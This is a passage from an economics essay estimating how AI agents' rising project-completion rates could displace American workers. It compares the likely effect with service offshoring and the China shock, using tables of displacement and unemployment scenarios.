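The best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard in October 2025, 15.8 percent in July 2026 and 41.3 percent in November 2026. The November figure is Anthropic's result for Fable 5.2. According to Hinchcliffe, Anthropic's comparison gives 21.3 percent for its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's review of the model, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), singles out the 41.3 percent result as a large and important gain but finds Opus 5.5 just as good for most everyday purposes.

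The rate has doubled about every three months, which cannot continue, since two more doublings would take it past 100 percent. Some of the rise comes from better testing conditions rather than better models. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Companies can use the same methods, so the gains from them are real.

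The 41.3 percent figure covers self-contained projects that come with a written brief and all the necessary files. Few office jobs arrive in that form, so the figure does not mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of jobs. Offshoring managers had to put work into that form before they could send it abroad, and companies that want to hand whole projects to AI may have to do the same. In July, the agents' success rate did not fall as the time a professional needed rose. Agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some that took people hours.

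Businesses are adopting AI more slowly. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is over 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that almost four years after ChatGPT's release, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day.

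Price and unreliability explain some of the delay. Many tasks are not worth the cost of Fable 5.2, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Companies have also struggled to make projects work. In a 2025 S&P Global survey of more than 1,000 firms in North America and Europe, 42 percent had abandoned most of their AI projects that year, up from 17 percent in 2024, according to *Is Another China Shock Lurking?* (Stimson Center, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since then. Employees can also slow adoption, and nearly a third admit to sabotaging their company's AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*).

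Adoption figures can hide rapid change, because a law firm counts as one user whether it has AI tidy up its letters or draft all its contracts. Offshore suppliers had to recruit and train more people to take on more work, whereas a company that already uses AI can switch to a better model as soon as the developer releases it. Reorganising the work around AI is slower, but a company has to do most of that only once.

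### How many workers could lose their jobs

The United States has about 160 million workers, so 27 percent is about 43 million. If AI displaced a tenth of those 43 million over five years, about 0.9 million a year would lose their jobs. If it displaced half, about 4.3 million a year would. The Economic Innovation Group puts job losses from layoffs and closures at roughly 30 million a year, even outside recessions.

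The effect on unemployment depends on how long people take to find other work. If 0.86 million people lose their jobs each year and each takes six months to find another, about 0.43 million are unemployed at any time, or 0.25 percent of a labour force of 173 million.

| Share of exposed workers displaced over five years | Workers a year | Share of ordinary job losses | Added unemployment, six months' search | Added unemployment, one year's search |
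|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.9 million | 3% | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
| A quarter | 2.2 million | 7% | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Half | 4.3 million | 14% | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| All | 8.6 million | 29% | 2.5 points | 5 points |

Even the lowest of these is more than three times Forrester's forecast for offshoring, about 260,000 jobs a year. It also exceeds the net employment growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected from 2024 to 2034, about half a million jobs a year. Displacing a tenth of exposed workers would therefore be hard to see in job-loss figures, but it could still stop employment from growing if few of those workers found newly created jobs.

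Amodei's warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment rests on much stronger assumptions. If every exposed worker lost their job within five years and took a year to find another, unemployment would rise by 5 percentage points. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, many people would have to be out of work for several years, perhaps because AI had also eliminated the jobs they might have moved to.

Few employers have reported cuts on this scale. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the total for the year would be over 200,000, about a quarter of the number in the first row of the table and close to Forrester's forecast for offshoring. The count leaves out companies that cut jobs without mentioning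 AI or stop hiring. It may also include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

We can also use these totals to roughly test the computing limit. Doing the work of 4.3 million people for 2,000 hours a year each would cost $52 billion to $112 billion at the $6 to $13 an hour from the July freelance tests, or about one to three times the annual revenue of the Philippine outsourcing industry. Doing the work of half the exposed workers, or 21.6 million people, would cost $260 billion to $560 billion a year, before counting failed attempts.

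A shortage of computing power could well delay the larger displacement by years, as Ozimek expects, particularly if AI's other uses also grow, but it is much less likely to prevent the smaller one. As models improve, developers can also get more work from the same chips, whereas Indian companies could not raise output per graduate nearly as quickly.

### The China shock

Cheap imports began to close American factories in the 1990s. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports grew by 30 percent a year for five years. Economists had expected the people who lost their jobs to move to other work or other places. In many towns in the Midwest and the South they did neither, and some stopped looking for work. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson named this the China shock.

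The Economic Innovation Group measured each industry's exposure to Chinese imports by how much those imports rose, as a share of the industry's output, between 1991 and 2007. The rise was 77 percentage points in footwear and 70 in toys and sporting goods. About 82 percent of American workers were in industries with no exposure. The most exposed 5 percent, around 6 million people, all worked in manufacturing industries where the rise was at least 15 points.

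The group estimates that the China shock eliminated 1 to 2 million jobs. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The gains will be substantial’*, gives about 4 million for a different period, 2001 to 2019. By the lower estimates, the shock eliminated 60,000 to 125,000 jobs a year, less than half of 1 percent of ordinary job losses and less than half of what Forrester forecast for offshoring. Job losses that are small nationally can therefore do lasting harm, so comparisons with ordinary job losses are not a reliable way to judge the damage.

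The group argues that the harm was so great because of where the losses fell and who bore them. It compared commuting zones, areas where people live and work. Average exposure to Chinese imports in the ten worst-hit zones was 5.8 times that of the average zone, while the ratio for AI is only 1.2. Losses spread across the country are easier to absorb, because when a town loses its main employer, shops and restaurants lose customers too, and there are few other jobs nearby.

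AI-exposed workers are also better educated.

| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Most exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workforce | 5% | 27% |
| Exposure in the ten worst-hit areas, relative to the average | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| High school education or less | About 60% | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the best-paid third of workers | About a third | 43% |

Education levels rose between the two periods, but the gap remains when the group compares each set of workers with others of its time. The gap matters because well-paid workers fared much better in the China shock. Over 16 years, low-wage workers in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports lost the equivalent of 1.2 years of their initial earnings, relative to similar workers elsewhere. The best-paid third lost almost nothing, since they tended to leave early for other industries. Places with many graduates also recovered.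 Raleigh, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, were among the most exposed areas, and Ozimek says both did fine.

This also fits service offshoring, which left no equivalent of the abandoned factory town. The office jobs at risk were spread across many cities, and well-educated workers held many of them. But offshoring may also have displaced too few people to cause such damage anywhere.

### The case for a larger shock

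Torsten Slok, the economist who expects AI to expand the call centre industry, sees a close parallel between AI and the China shock and considers that good news. He points out that overall US unemployment stayed low after 2001 and that cheaper Chinese parts helped American manufacturers raise their real output by 50 percent by 2024. Those gains are compatible with severe losses in particular towns, so they do not show that displaced workers will recover.

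The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, draws a gloomier parallel in which the middle class suffers this time, and it wants governments to start retraining people before the losses arrive. Digital Planet's *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, from Tufts University, identifies cities with many white-collar workers as the next places at risk. The Economic Innovation Group's figures do not support a concentration like that of the China shock. But well-paid professionals spend more than most people, so a city that lost many of them would probably lose more restaurant and shop jobs than one would expect from the number of layoffs.

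Autor thinks AI will affect workers differently from the China shock. Chinese competition hurt American companies, while AI will make many of them more productive, which gives them a strong reason to adopt it. He expects AI to displace workers by function instead of by industry or region, so the changes could be even larger, although no single profession would disappear.

The main weakness in the reassuring comparison is that about seven workers are exposed to AI for every one who was highly exposed to Chinese imports. The China shock eliminated 1 to 2 million jobs, equal to 17 to 33 percent of the 6 million highly exposed workers, though some of the losses were in other industries. If AI displaced the same share of the 43 million workers exposed to it, 7 to 14 million people would lose their jobs. That would be 0.5 to 0.9 million a year if spread over 16 years, or 1.4 to 2.9 million a year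 over five.

The even spread of AI exposure is less reassuring because average exposure is high. If local exposure follows the national shares, about 29 percent of workers in the ten areas worst hit by Chinese imports were highly exposed (the national share of 5 percent × 5.8). For AI, the share would be 27 percent in an average area and 32 percent in the ten most exposed. The typical American city may therefore be about as exposed to AI as the worst-hit factory towns were to Chinese imports. Half-exposed office jobs may be much safer than jobs in a shoe factory, but the ratio of 1.2 between the ten areas most exposed to AI and the average area does not establish that.

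The averages for education also hide about 7 million workers (17 percent of 43 million) with no more than a high school education, roughly twice as many as in the group most exposed to Chinese imports. These workers may also be the most likely to lose their jobs, since Dominski and colleagues found that the recent decline among young workers was clearest for those without degrees.

Graduates could also find it harder to adapt than they did in the 2000s. An engineer at a furniture factory could move to a bank or a software company, which Chinese imports did not threaten. An accountant who loses a job to AI may find that jobs in law, finance and marketing are shrinking for the same reason. Ozimek replies that well-qualified people can accept slightly worse jobs, while workers in the lowest jobs have no such option. That is probably right, but if many graduates took worse jobs, they would compete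 with less educated workers for them.

The Economic Innovation Group thinks AI is unlikely to displace a very large number of workers suddenly, mainly because computing capacity is limited. It also argues that the Federal Reserve could respond to a national slump by cutting interest rates, a measure that did little for isolated factory towns, and that rapid growth would pay for help to those who lost out. Lower rates would help restaurants and builders that had lost customers, but would do less for claims clerks, because expanding companies could buy more AI instead of hiring.

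AI could also hurt workers without eliminating many jobs. Lichtenberg reports that by July 2026 Slok was arguing that AI was holding down wages but not reducing the number of jobs. Blinder suspected the same of offshoring in 2007, although his later survey did not confirm it. If Slok is right, counts of displaced workers will understate the harm, because employers may be able to pay workers less just by credibly threatening to replace them with AI.
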